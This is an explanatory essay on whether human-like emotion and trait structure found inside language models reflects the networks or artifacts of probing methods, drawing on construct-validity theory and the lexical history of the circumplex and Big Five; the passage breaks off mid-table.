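# Human-like structure inside AI models: when it is evidence and when it is a probing artifact

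## How human-like structure is found inside a model

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Some of this research looks for human psychology inside language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher takes a set of concepts that psychologists have already mapped in people, usually emotions or character traits, works out how the model represents each one internally, and compares the result with the psychologists' map. The two are often similar, with emotions ordered from unpleasant to pleasant, near-synonyms close together, and opposites far apart.

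When a new method for looking inside a model finds a pattern that psychologists already know, the match suggests that the method is picking up something real and that the model organises emotions or traits roughly as people do. Either conclusion can be wrong, because the researcher chooses the words, texts, human ratings and statistics, and any of these could produce the pattern with little contribution from the network.

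Since April 2026, much of the work on emotions in language models has started from an Anthropic study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. In it, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted internal representations of 171 emotion concepts from the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that these representations differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is and, after that, in how agitated it is, which are also the two main dimensions in many psychologists' maps of human feeling. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the published method on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model whose weights are public, and documented several details that the original leaves open.

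### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each input token in the token-embedding table, which holds one fixed list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. At this stage the numbers don't depend on context, so "cold" has the same numbers in a sentence about the weather as in one about an unfriendly person.

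The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an adjustment to every token's list. The adjustment can depend on earlier tokens, so after a few layers the numbers for "cold" may differ between the two sentences. Papers often call the running total of these adjustments the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one piece of input. Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers, and each of its activations has 4,608 numbers. Anthropic has not disclosed how many layers Claude Sonnet 4.5 has, but Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.

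A single number in such a list rarely means much on its own, so researchers treat the whole list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts. They compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that predicts a property from another model's activations. The simplest probe is a single direction. Multiplying each number in the activation by the corresponding number in the direction and adding up the products measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Researchers can also train a probe on labelled examples. In a side experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues trained one to recognise which of 15 emotions a character had in generated dialogues, including some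 in which the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. On held-out dialogues, the probe picked the right emotion between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But when they ran the same probe over ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

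### The maps that psychologists drew

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Terror and gloom both have low valence, but terror has high arousal and gloom has low. *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) proposed that emotion concepts fall in a circle around these two axes, which psychologists call the circumplex: pleasure at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135, displeasure at 180, then depression, sleepiness and relaxation on the way back to pleasure. *The Structure of Current Affect* (Barrett and Russell, 1999) reported that the same two dimensions had appeared in people's reports of their own feelings, in the meanings of emotion words across many cultures, and in ratings of facial expressions.

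Psychologists place individual words on the axes by asking people to rate each word and averaging the ratings. These averages are called human norms. Anthropic's comparison uses norms that Russell and the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, for which 300 people rated 151 emotion terms.

Character traits, like emotions, can be described along a few dimensions. People whom others call talkative also tend to be called sociable and energetic, so one trait dimension, extraversion, can stand in for many trait words. Warmth and competence similarly summarize the impressions people form of one another. The method for emotions works for traits with little change. Sofroniew and colleagues call it standard practice to compute a direction from mean activations on texts that differ in a target concept, and they note that researchers had already identified directions for sycophancy and "evilness".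 A researcher can build such a trait vector for each of several hundred adjectives and then test whether the vectors line up along warmth, just as one tests whether emotions line up along valence.

### From 171 words to 171 vectors

The study began with a list of 171 words, ranging from obvious emotions such as happy, angry and afraid to states that some people would not call emotions, such as sleepy, stubborn and stuck. For each word, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories about a character in that state, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. The topics were everyday situations at home or at work, such as a neighbour wanting to install a fence or an athlete having to switch positions.

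The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. Without this ban, the vector for "angry" might represent little more than the word "angry". In the stories, a nervous character paces outside the coach's office with sweaty palms, and a calm one keeps chopping vegetables in even strokes after hearing that the head chef has retired. Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to confirm that the intended feeling was there. However, the ban doesn't remove other words that tend to appear with an emotion, such as mentions of palms, fists or steady breathing.

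Next, the researchers ran the stories back through the same model and recorded the activations at each layer. They averaged each story's activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, because they expected the emotion to be apparent by then. They then averaged across the 1,200 stories for each emotion, which gave one list of numbers, mₑ, per emotion and layer.

Much of that list has nothing to do with the emotion in question. It reflects English, fiction, and paragraphs about neighbours and fences. To strip this away, the authors subtracted the average over all the emotions:

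vₑ = mₑ − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₇₁) / 171

The result is a difference-of-means vector, called an emotion vector when the concept is an emotion. Because the stories for all 171 emotions share the same 100 topics, topic details such as fences and neighbours largely cancel out. The vector reflects the average difference between the stories for one emotion and the stories for the rest, which includes both the emotion itself and any pattern the story generator tends to produce alongside it.

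One more step deals with leftovers. The authors found that things unrelated to emotion could sometimes influence the model's activation along these vectors. They therefore generated neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, about code, facts and practical tasks, under a prompt that ruled out even polite enthusiasm. They worked out the main directions in which activations vary on this neutral text, took as many as they needed to cover 50 percent of the variance, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. In the notation of van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, who applied a similar recipe to two smaller open models, the removal amounts to

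wₑ = vₑ − Σₖ (vₑ · pₖ) pₖ

where each pₖ is one of the neutral directions, scaled to length 1, and the dot stands for the multiply-and-add operation of a probe. The formula measures how far the emotion vector extends along each neutral direction and takes exactly that much away. On Gemma, Hollowell found that the step removed 18 percent of the raw variance. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without it, and they add that some confounds from the dataset probably remain in the vectors. The neutral texts are assistant dialogues, after all, so a quirk that exists only in fiction, and only for some emotions, can pass through untouched.

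Before examining how the vectors are arranged, the researchers checked that each one responds to its own emotion. Across a large collection of ordinary documents, the vectors activated most strongly on passages that illustrate the matching emotion. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes another check, in which a user mentions having taken some Tylenol and asks for advice. When only the dose in the prompt is changed, rising towards a lethal amount, activation along the "afraid" vector rises and activation along the "calm" vector falls. The researchers also found that adding the vectors to the model's activations changed its behaviour, which is separate evidence from the arrangement.

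### A worked example with four emotions

The arrangement comes from principal component analysis. As a small example, suppose a network's activations have two numbers instead of thousands, and there are four emotions: joy, calm, fear and gloom. Two joy stories give the activations (10, 8) and (12, 6), so the mean for joy is (11, 7). The table below gives the other means. Subtracting the average of the four means, (7, 5), from each mean gives the emotion vectors.

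| Emotion | Mean activation | Emotion vector | Position on first component | Position on second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (11, 7) | (4, 2) | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Calm | (9, 9) | (2, 4) | 4.2 | −1.4 |
| Fear | (5, 1) | (−2, −4) | −4.2 | 1.4 |
| Gloom | (3, 3) | (−4, −2) | −4.2 | −1.4 |

The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors spread out most. Here it is the diagonal on which both numbers rise together, (1, 1) scaled to length 1. Joy's position on it is the sum of joy's two numbers divided by the square root of 2, which is 6 / 1.41, or about 4.2. The squares of the four vectors' positions add up to 72, and the squares of their lengths add up to 80, so this direction accounts for 72/80, or 90 percent, of the variance. The second component is at right angles to the first and accounts for the remaining 10 percent.

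The procedure uses no information about what the emotions are, yet its first component has joy and calm at one end and fear and gloom at the other, which a researcher would call valence. The second component separates joy and fear from calm and gloom, which looks like arousal. To support these labels, the researcher compares the components with human ratings. If people rate the pleasantness of joy at 8, calm at 7, gloom at 3 and fear at 2, those ratings correlate with the positions on the first component at r = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. The sign of the correlation is arbitrary, because the directions (−1, −1) and (1, 1) describe the same line.

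A researcher's choice of neutral text can change the map. In this small example, if the neutral texts varied only in the second number, the neutral-text step would set that number to zero in every vector and leave joy at 4, calm at 2, fear at −2 and gloom at −4 on a single line. The line would still show valence, but arousal would no longer have its own axis.

### The map of Claude's emotion vectors

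Sofroniew and colleagues first compared pairs of the real vectors. Fear and anxiety had similar directions, as did joy and excitement, while joy and sadness had a negative cosine similarity. When they sorted the 171 vectors into ten clusters, most of the groups made sense. For example, 25 words for hostility and irritation were grouped together, as were nine words for peaceful contentment. Some placements were odder. The largest cluster, with 41 words, included "amazed" and "awestruck" alongside "terrified", and "infatuated" was in the group labelled Despair and Shame.

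The main result came from principal component analysis. The first component explains about 27 percent of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains about 14 percent and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. (One caption in the paper gives 26 and 15 percent; Hollowell noticed the mismatch and used the percentages labeled on the figures.) The second component matches arousal less closely than the plot suggests because, according to the paper, arousal corresponds to a mixture of the second and third components, depending on the layer.

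Only 45 of the 171 words also appear in the 1977 norms. Across those 45, position on the first component correlates with human valence ratings at r = 0.81, and position on the second correlates with human arousal ratings at r = 0.66. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance in common, about 66 percent for valence and 44 percent for arousal. These are strong relations for a procedure that never used the ratings. They would be less impressive if the procedure had been designed to find the two axes. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), for instance, gets its axes from a regression fitted to the valence and arousal scores that the model itself gave to emotion words. That method was bound to produce some valence axis, so the informative result is how well the axis fits.

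The first two components together cover about 41 percent of the variance in Claude's emotion vectors. The rest lies in directions that the two-dimensional plot leaves out. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the plot reproduces the human circumplex "coarsely".

They also tested how stable the map is across layers by computing the similarities between all pairs of emotion vectors at 14 layers through the central part of the model and comparing the resulting tables, a form of representational similarity analysis. The tables stayed much the same from the early-middle layers to the late ones. In another test, the researchers generated dialogues in which two speakers have different emotions, and extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two sets point in nearly unrelated directions, with cosine similarities close to zero, yet their tables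 of pairwise similarities closely resemble each other and the table from the stories. The network may contain the same map of emotions in more than one place. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated all of these texts, and if the map comes from how Claude writes about each emotion, it should reappear in every set of vectors extracted from that writing.

### What the authors made of it

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this map particularly surprising. They expected that a simple embedding model applied to their stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might show similar structure, and they presented the geometry as a "sanity check" that the vectors encode meaningful emotional content. They attributed the human-like structure to training on human text, which already contains the structure of human emotion. They also distinguished representing the concept of an emotion from feeling one, and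 took no position on whether a language model could have experiences. Their argument relies mostly on the experiments on behaviour.

Summaries can easily lose the cautious reading. The paper concludes that the structure of the model's emotion space "reflects human psychology", and Anthropic told general readers that the patterns echo it. Both statements are fair descriptions of the plot, but neither establishes how much of the plot comes from the network.

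The four toy emotions show why that is hard to settle. Suppose the two numbers in each mean were the rates at which smiles and sunlight appear in the stories, rather than measurements from a neural network: 11 and 7 for joy, 9 and 9 for calm, 5 and 1 for fear, 3 and 3 for gloom. The subtraction, the two components and the correlation of 0.98 would be exactly the same, so a table of word use could be mistaken for a map of a model's emotions. The real study also leaves room for other explanations of a human-like arrangement. The model wrote its own test material. The researchers chose 171 words, and the ratings cover about a quarter of them. And when Hollowell ran the same analysis on Gemma's token-embedding table alone, before any layer had computed anything, much of the arrangement was already there, including a good part of valence but little of arousal.

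## Stating the claim so that it could fail

If word counts could produce the same result as a probe, whether that is a problem for a study depends on what the study claims. It doesn't weaken the claim that a probe can read emotions off a model's activations, but it may defeat the claim that the network itself arranges emotions as people do. Researchers draw at least five claims from plots like the one of Claude's emotion vectors, and each needs its own evidence.

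### Five claims, from weak to strong

| Claim | Applied to Claude's emotion vectors | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can tell from the activations which emotion a passage conveys | The probe does no better than guessing on new passages |
| Arranged as in people | The vectors lie in roughly the order that human ratings give | Positions have little relation to the ratings |
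| Computed | The network's layers produce that order | Word counts from the same stories match the ratings equally well |
| Used | The network relies on the order when it produces text | Disrupting the order leaves the output unchanged |
| Possessed | The model is afraid, or is warm | Depends on a theory of what fear or warmth requires |

The claim that a network uses a representation and the claim that its representations have a human-like order do not imply each other. A network could use a direction for fear without arranging its representations of emotions in a human-like order, and a human-like order could exist in the activations without affecting anything the network does.

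The usual evidence for decodability is a probe's accuracy on new examples. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows that we can learn little from this about what the probe measures. For a restaurant review, let T be 1 if it praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the food. A clean score equals T, and a mixed score equals T + 0.5N. Every review that praises the service gets at least 1 on the mixed score and every other review gets at most 0.5, so both scores separate the two groups perfectly. But if someone edits a review to remove its praise of the food, only the mixed score changes.

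Klein found the same thing in real probes, trained on two open models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, opinions of food and service agreed in 90 percent of the training reviews. Changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good and bad service, across probes of the smaller model that were statistically tied for the best accuracy. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, changing only the person's gender moved the "occupation" score by 9 to 42 percent of the gap between the two occupations. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the systematic effect. An emotion probe can have the same problem. If frightened characters in the generated stories nearly always have sweaty palms, a probe for fear can be very accurate and still partly detect sweaty palms.

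A claim about arrangement needs human ratings and a prediction about which axis should correlate with which rating. In Gemma, Hollowell found correlations of 0.72 between the first component and human pleasantness ratings, and 0.67 between the second component and arousal. It matters as much that the first component barely correlated with arousal (−0.13) and the second barely correlated with pleasantness (−0.02). Fitting the axes to the ratings can inflate such figures. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, the first component correlated with valence at 0.89 at one layer. Fitting by regression raised this to 0.97 and reached 0.87 for arousal, using only 27 emotion labels.

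To show that the network computes the arrangement, a researcher has to compare the arrangement with what was already in the input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which proposes a definition of a "world model" inside a network, observes that research on probes doesn't always distinguish the world from the data. In the emotion stories, the world is a character's fear and the data are the words on the page. A probe that predicts fear from activations may be using information that was just as easy to extract from the words.

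Evidence that a model uses a structure comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes the activations and observes the output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* calls this an important validity check. But the intervention has to test the specific claim. If adding the "afraid" vector makes a model write more fearfully, the model responds to that direction. It might respond the same way if the other 170 vectors were scattered at random, so the experiment is better evidence that the model uses this vector than that it uses the arrangement of all 171.

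Claiming that a model has fear is different from claiming that it represents fear. A novel represents fear without being afraid. We can decode fear from a model's activations, find that its emotion representations are arranged as they are in humans, and steer its behavior with them, but none of this shows that the model is afraid without a theory of what else fear involves.

### How far a match should move belief

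A test of a claim is only useful if the claim's rivals predict something different. One can put this as a ratio of two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the pattern if the claim is true) / (chance of the pattern if only a rival explanation is true)

Multiplying the odds one gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should give it afterwards.

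Suppose the claim is that the network computes a human-like arrangement, and the rival is that the words of the stories already contain it. A researcher thinks the two are equally likely. If a human-like plot has a 0.9 chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 0.8 chance if the rival is true, the ratio is 1.125, and seeing the plot raises the researcher's belief in the claim from 50 percent to 53 percent. If the chance under the rival is only 0.1, the ratio is 9, and the same plot raises that belief to 90 percent.

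The weak test can lower belief in the claim more than it can raise it. If the plot does not appear, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.2, and belief drops from 50 percent to 33 percent.

Sofroniew and colleagues expected a much simpler model to show similar structure. Anyone who shares that expectation thinks the pattern would probably appear even if Claude's layers did not produce it, so they should treat the plot as very weak evidence that the layers do. Researchers can estimate that probability by running the same analysis on word counts, or on a network with random weights, and seeing how often the pattern appears.

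Repeating the study on more models adds less evidence if they are all given the same stories, because any pattern in the stories is there for every model. Ten results with a ratio of 1.125 each would give a combined ratio of about 3.2 only if they were independent. Hollowell describes the material behind both the Claude and the Gemma maps as "Claude-rendered emotion". The agreement between the two maps therefore makes a quirk of one network less likely, but it does little to rule out that the pattern comes from Claude's writing.

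### One match, two conclusions

Researchers draw two inferences from a match, and they are easy to confuse. One is that the method works, because it found a structure psychologists already knew. This assumes the model is human-like. The other is that the model is human-like, because the method found human structure in it, which assumes the method works. The Anthropic paper draws a cautious version of the first inference in its "sanity check" and of the second in its conclusion.

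A calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose the method is either accurate or so dependent on the chosen words and texts that it produces a human-like plot for any model. The model's real structure is either human-like or different. A researcher assigns each of the four combinations a 25 percent probability and then sees a human-like plot.

| Method | Model's real arrangement | Chance of a human-like plot | Probability after seeing one |
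|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Human-like | 0.9 | 32% |
| Accurate | Different | 0.1 | 4% |
| Imposes the pattern | Human-like | 0.9 | 32% |
| Imposes the pattern | Different | 0.9 | 32% |

The probability that the model is human-like rises from 50 to 64 percent. But the probability that the method is accurate falls from 50 to 36 percent, because a method that always produces the human pattern is more likely to produce the plot than an accurate one.

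Now suppose that a bad method returns noise and produces a human-like plot only a tenth of the time. The same plot then raises both probabilities to 83 percent. So a match can support both conclusions, but only if we already know that a faulty method wouldn't produce the pattern by itself. We can't learn this from the plot, but we can test the method on a system known to lack the structure. Testing it on a system known to be human-like wouldn't help, because an accurate method and one that imposes the pattern would both pass.

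Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described the same difficulty in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the classic paper on construct validity. When a test and a theory disagree, they wrote, the result shows only that the bridge between them is unreliable, and nobody can use it "unless one end is placed on solider ground". They used the thermometer to show how an instrument can earn trust. People first trusted thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. Later they found that different observers got the same readings, that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and that a theory of molecular motion explained why mercury expands. People now trust a thermometer over their sense of touch. A method for reading emotions off activations could earn trust in a similar way, through successes that don't depend on reproducing the circumplex.

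The human side of the comparison is not always well established either. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### What makes a measure valid

Because nobody can observe anxiety directly, Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking an anxiety questionnaire against a network of expected relations, which they called a nomological network. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In their example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and they are higher in patients with an anxiety disorder than in other groups. The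 scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

For the "afraid" vector, such a network might include the predictions that its activation rises when a described danger grows, falls when the danger passes, and stays the same when only the length or language of the text changes. A correlation with human norms is only one part of the network, so a study that reports nothing else has too little evidence, like the psychologist who has only the sweating palms.

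Cronbach and Meehl wanted bounds on a test's validity rather than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid". If a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes such knowledge, then at least 16 percent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with creative problem-solving in a laboratory, roughly 36 percent is relevant, so the relevant share probably lies between 36 and 84 percent. They also insisted that a new interpretation needs new data. A researcher who finds that a component does not fit arousal and decides that it must be dominance can't use the same 45 words to confirm the new label.

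Forty years later, Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the meaning someone gives a score, and not to the test itself. He distinguished six aspects of the evidence. A human-like plot bears mainly on the structural aspect, which is whether the scores have the same internal structure as the thing they are supposed to measure. The other five leave plenty to ask about the emotion vectors:

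- Content: do 171 words and a set of everyday stories cover emotion adequately?
- Substantive: does the network go through the processes that the interpretation assumes?
- Generalizability: does the map survive new texts and new models?
- External: do the scores agree with other measures of the same emotion, and stay independent of measures of other things?
- Consequential: what happens if a company uses the scores, for example to monitor a deployed model?

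Messick also named two general threats. A measure can leave out part of the concept or pick up things outside it. The sweaty palms in the stories are an example of the second.

In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden objected to this tradition's emphasis. They argued that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, correlations are at most a sign of validity. The Tylenol example shows why it matters which attribute is named. Changing the dose changed the "afraid" activation, which is the kind of causal link this definition requires. But the dose changed the danger described in the text, so the experiment supports reading the vector as a measure of that danger, or of the fear it calls for. It does not show that the vector measures any fear on the model's part.

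### When the respondent is a language model

In 2025 and 2026 several researchers applied these ideas to AI. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the three accounts and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. Borsboom's account would require showing that something like reasoning exists inside a model and causes its test scores. Interpretability could in principle show that, but Freiesleben finds that it has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Messick's account avoids the question of whether reasoning exists inside the model but gives little help in defining it. Cronbach and Meehl's account seems right for claims about arrangement, which concern relations. It is too lenient for claims about use and possession, which concern causes or existence, because the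 expected correlations can all hold even when the claimed cause or thing is absent.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2027) argues that a scale that works for people is not valid for a language model just because the model can fill it in, since changing the respondent changes what a score could mean. When a person agrees with "I worry about the future", psychologists can assume a continuing self that has a future and can come to harm. Nobody has established these things for a language model. Lin cites models that agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. Lin calls a statistical regularity in a model's output a "measurement phantom" when researchers mistake it for a psychological phenomenon.

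Lin's examples are mostly questionnaires, but the emotion map is a looser comparison because the instrument differs as well as the respondent. People rated words, while the network processed stories. The correlation with human valence ratings therefore doesn't show that people and the model responded alike to the same procedure.

Stronger claims also need more evidence. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) sets out which evidence each kind of study needs. Describing a model's behavioural patterns in psychological terms requires, among other things, reliable measures and a sensible internal structure. Treating the system as a model of human cognition also requires causal interventions, such as removing a component to see whether the behaviour depends on it. "The model organises emotions as people do" could describe an arrangement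 or propose a theory about a process, and authors should say which they mean.

Researchers sometimes reduce many models' benchmark scores to a few underlying factors and interpret these as abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor appeared to be largely a proxy for model size. The first component of a set of emotion vectors could likewise be a proxy for something else that correlates with valence.

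### Four ways to be wrong

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for their number, so some seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems. It finds traces of sentiment even in a language model with random weights, and distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail.

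**Estimation error** is variation from the particular sample, random seed or settings, plus errors such as the one in the salmon study. With 45 words, Claude's arousal correlation of 0.66 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.80. The interval for valence, 0.68 to 0.89, includes Gemma's 0.72. Hollowell suspects that part of the difference between the two models reflects a different layout of the emotions, but 45 words are too few to tell. Searching for correlations adds false positives, since someone who correlates three components with two ratings at 14 layers runs 84 tests and should expect about four "significant" results from noise alone.

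**Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Valence and arousal may describe the two-dimensional map of Claude's emotion vectors well but the vectors as a whole poorly, because the map leaves out more than half of their variance.

**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. In the toy example, the smiles and the neural network are two such explanations, since they give identical numbers. The choice of axes is a milder case. Rotating the axes of a plot leaves every distance between emotions unchanged, so the distances cannot show that valence and arousal are the axes the network uses. Hollowell calls arousal in Gemma real, but not independent of the choice of axes.

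The remedy depends on the source of the ambiguity. For probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends narrowing the range of permitted explanations, for example by limiting how complex a probe may be. Causal experiments can be ambiguous because a network may have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. Removing one may then change nothing, even though the network normally uses it. In that case, researchers need more varied interventions. If the ambiguity remains, they should report every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

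**A mismatch between measurement and claim** occurs when a number is correct but measures something other than what is claimed. The paper's example is reporting that a probe can decode a concept as evidence that the network computes it. Moving to any stronger claim on the list of five without the evidence for it is the same mistake, and a larger sample makes the mistake more convincing without correcting it.

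*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses. Once a finding becomes a claim, researchers should say whether it is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives they have ruled out. For the emotion map, a claim of computation might read: "At a layer chosen in advance, the order of the emotion vectors along the first component matches human valence ratings better than an order computed from word counts in the same stories, and the difference is larger than resampling the words and stories would explain." The claim is wrong if the word counts match the ratings equally well.

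## What the human pattern itself measures

How much we can learn from a match with human ratings depends on what the ratings measure. If the circumplex describes how people feel, a model that reproduces it has something in common with human feeling. If it describes what emotion words mean, the model may only have learned those meanings, as anyone would expect of a language model. The same question applies to traits. Psychologists have argued over these two readings since the 1960s without fully settling the matter, partly because nearly all their data come from people using words.

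### How Russell arrived at the circle

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words, including ones that don't name emotions, on scales such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that could explain why many ratings rise and fall together. Their book *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957) reported three main dimensions: evaluation, potency and activity. Hollowell traces the norms that researchers now use on language models back to these studies, since evaluation and activity are recognisably valence and arousal.

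The 1977 norms behind the Claude and Gemma comparisons come from scales of this kind. Russell and Mehrabian found that people could rate emotion terms reliably on pleasure, arousal and a third dimension, dominance, which is related to Osgood's potency. The benchmark for a model's emotion map is therefore a set of judgements about words, which people could make without feeling the emotions.

The circle began as a drawing. In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), Russell recalls sketching emotions on a chalkboard as an undergraduate research assistant, placing similar ones near each other by intuition alone. His 1980 paper tested the idea on 28 emotion words in four ways, three of which drew on people's knowledge of the words.

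In the first test, 36 students sorted the words into eight categories, such as excitement and distress, and then placed the categories around a circle with opposites facing each other. Ten students produced exactly the predicted order. Because this task imposed a circle, Russell had 34 other students sort the words into groups by similarity. A scaling procedure then placed the words so that similar ones lay close together. The misfit fell from 0.288 with one dimension to 0.073 with two, but only slightly further, to 0.053, with three, so two dimensions were enough. The third test plotted people's ratings of each word's pleasure and arousal. Each of the three arrangements accounted for about 95 percent of the variance in the others.

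Russell suggested that the circle might come from the fuzzy boundaries of the words. Of the 36 students, 21 sorted "happy" under pleasure, 8 under excitement, 5 under contentment and 2 under arousal. If every word overlaps with its neighbours like this, the words form a continuous ring, and their meanings alone could explain the circle.

Only the fourth test asked about feelings. In it, 343 students rated how accurately several hundred adjectives described how they had felt so far that day. The first two principal components of the 28 emotion words accounted for 45.8 percent of the variance, and the words again fell roughly in a circle. Ratings of pleasure and arousal were unrelated across the 28 words, with a correlation of 0.03, but they correlated at 0.36 across the students, so people who felt better also tended to feel more activated.

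Russell explained that two things can be distinct in meaning and still be correlated in people's lives, as mental age and weight are. If people are delighted more often than tranquil, and bored more often than angry, then pleasure and arousal will correlate positively in their reports, whatever the words mean. Unlike judgements about words, reports of feelings therefore also reflect how often each state occurs.

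### From the dictionary to five factors

The main trait dimensions also come from words. Personality psychologists reasoned that if a difference between people matters socially, a language will probably have a word for it. In the usual procedure, which Saucier describes in *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, researchers take a representative set of common personality words from a dictionary, ask people to rate themselves or acquaintances on each one, and factor-analyse the correlations. An early English inventory had about 18,000 terms. Half a century of reducing such lists led to the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and openness or intellect.

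The Big Five are fairly robust. For *Universal features of personality traits from the observer's perspective* (2005), students in 50 cultures rated 11,985 people they knew well. The structure found in Americans' self-descriptions clearly reappeared in most cultures and was recognisable in all. However, the students all used the same personality inventory, so its items may have carried part of the structure between cultures. Agreement is weaker when researchers start from each language's own dictionary instead. Saucier cites a mean similarity of about 0.75 between matching factors from different studies, where 1 means they are identical. Six-factor solutions do about as well as five-factor ones.

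*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) traces warmth and competence to a different source, a 1968 study that applied a scaling procedure to people's judgements of how similar traits are. The study found one axis of social goodness and another of intellectual goodness, which later psychologists renamed warmth and competence. Psychologists call a person's assumptions about which traits go together an implicit personality theory.

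### Do traits lie in people or in words?

In 1966 Passini and Norman asked students to rate classmates they had just met. The students had spent less than 15 minutes in the same room, with no chance to talk. Their ratings still gave much the same five factors as ratings by people who knew each other well. The students could hardly have learned who was conscientious, but they already knew that "careful" and "responsible" go together.

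The anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade generalized results of this kind into the systematic distortion hypothesis. They proposed that people who rate others from memory confuse "what is like what" with "what goes with what". Raters remember traits with similar meanings as occurring in the same people, even when they did not observe this.

Testing the hypothesis requires three tables covering the same kinds of behaviour. The first holds correlations between behaviours as observers recorded them on the spot, the second holds correlations between the same observers' later ratings from memory, and the third holds judgements of how similar the behaviours are in meaning. Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies that allowed the comparison. The memory table correlated at 0.75 on average with the meaning table, but only at about 0.25 with the table of recorded behaviour, which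 correlated at 0.26 with the meaning table.

In Newcomb's 1931 observations of 30 boys at a summer camp, the records made on the spot showed a correlation of 0.08 between loudly expressing delight or disapproval and talking a lot at the table. In the later ratings, the correlation was 0.92. Shweder and D'Andrade thought the observers had filled in an extraverted character that the boys' behaviour didn't show. They accepted that people differ in stable ways and doubted only that these differences are organised into the traits we name.

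### The replies

Critics replied that counts of behaviour are a poor standard of truth. Jack Block and colleagues argued in 1979 that complex psychological concepts can't be reduced to simple counts. Shweder and D'Andrade answered that without simple, direct measures nobody could tell whether memory had distorted anything. *Personality Traits* (Romer and Revelle, 1984) then identified a specific fault in the counts.

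Observers in such studies usually tick the one category that best fits each act. Taking charge of a meeting is both dominant and extraverted, but an observer who ticks "dominant" leaves "extraverted" blank. If there are eight categories and each occurs once, any two columns of ticks correlate at −0.14, however similar the categories are in meaning. In the later ratings, raters score each person on every trait. The two tables of correlations could therefore differ even if the observers remembered perfectly.

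Romer and Revelle demonstrated this with eight graduate students, who read 32 one-line observations of eight invented people, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four of the students chose which of eight traits best fit each observation, and the other four rated each observation on all eight traits. All the students later rated the invented people from memory.

| Average correlation between tables | Students who chose one trait | Students who rated all eight |
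|---|---|---|
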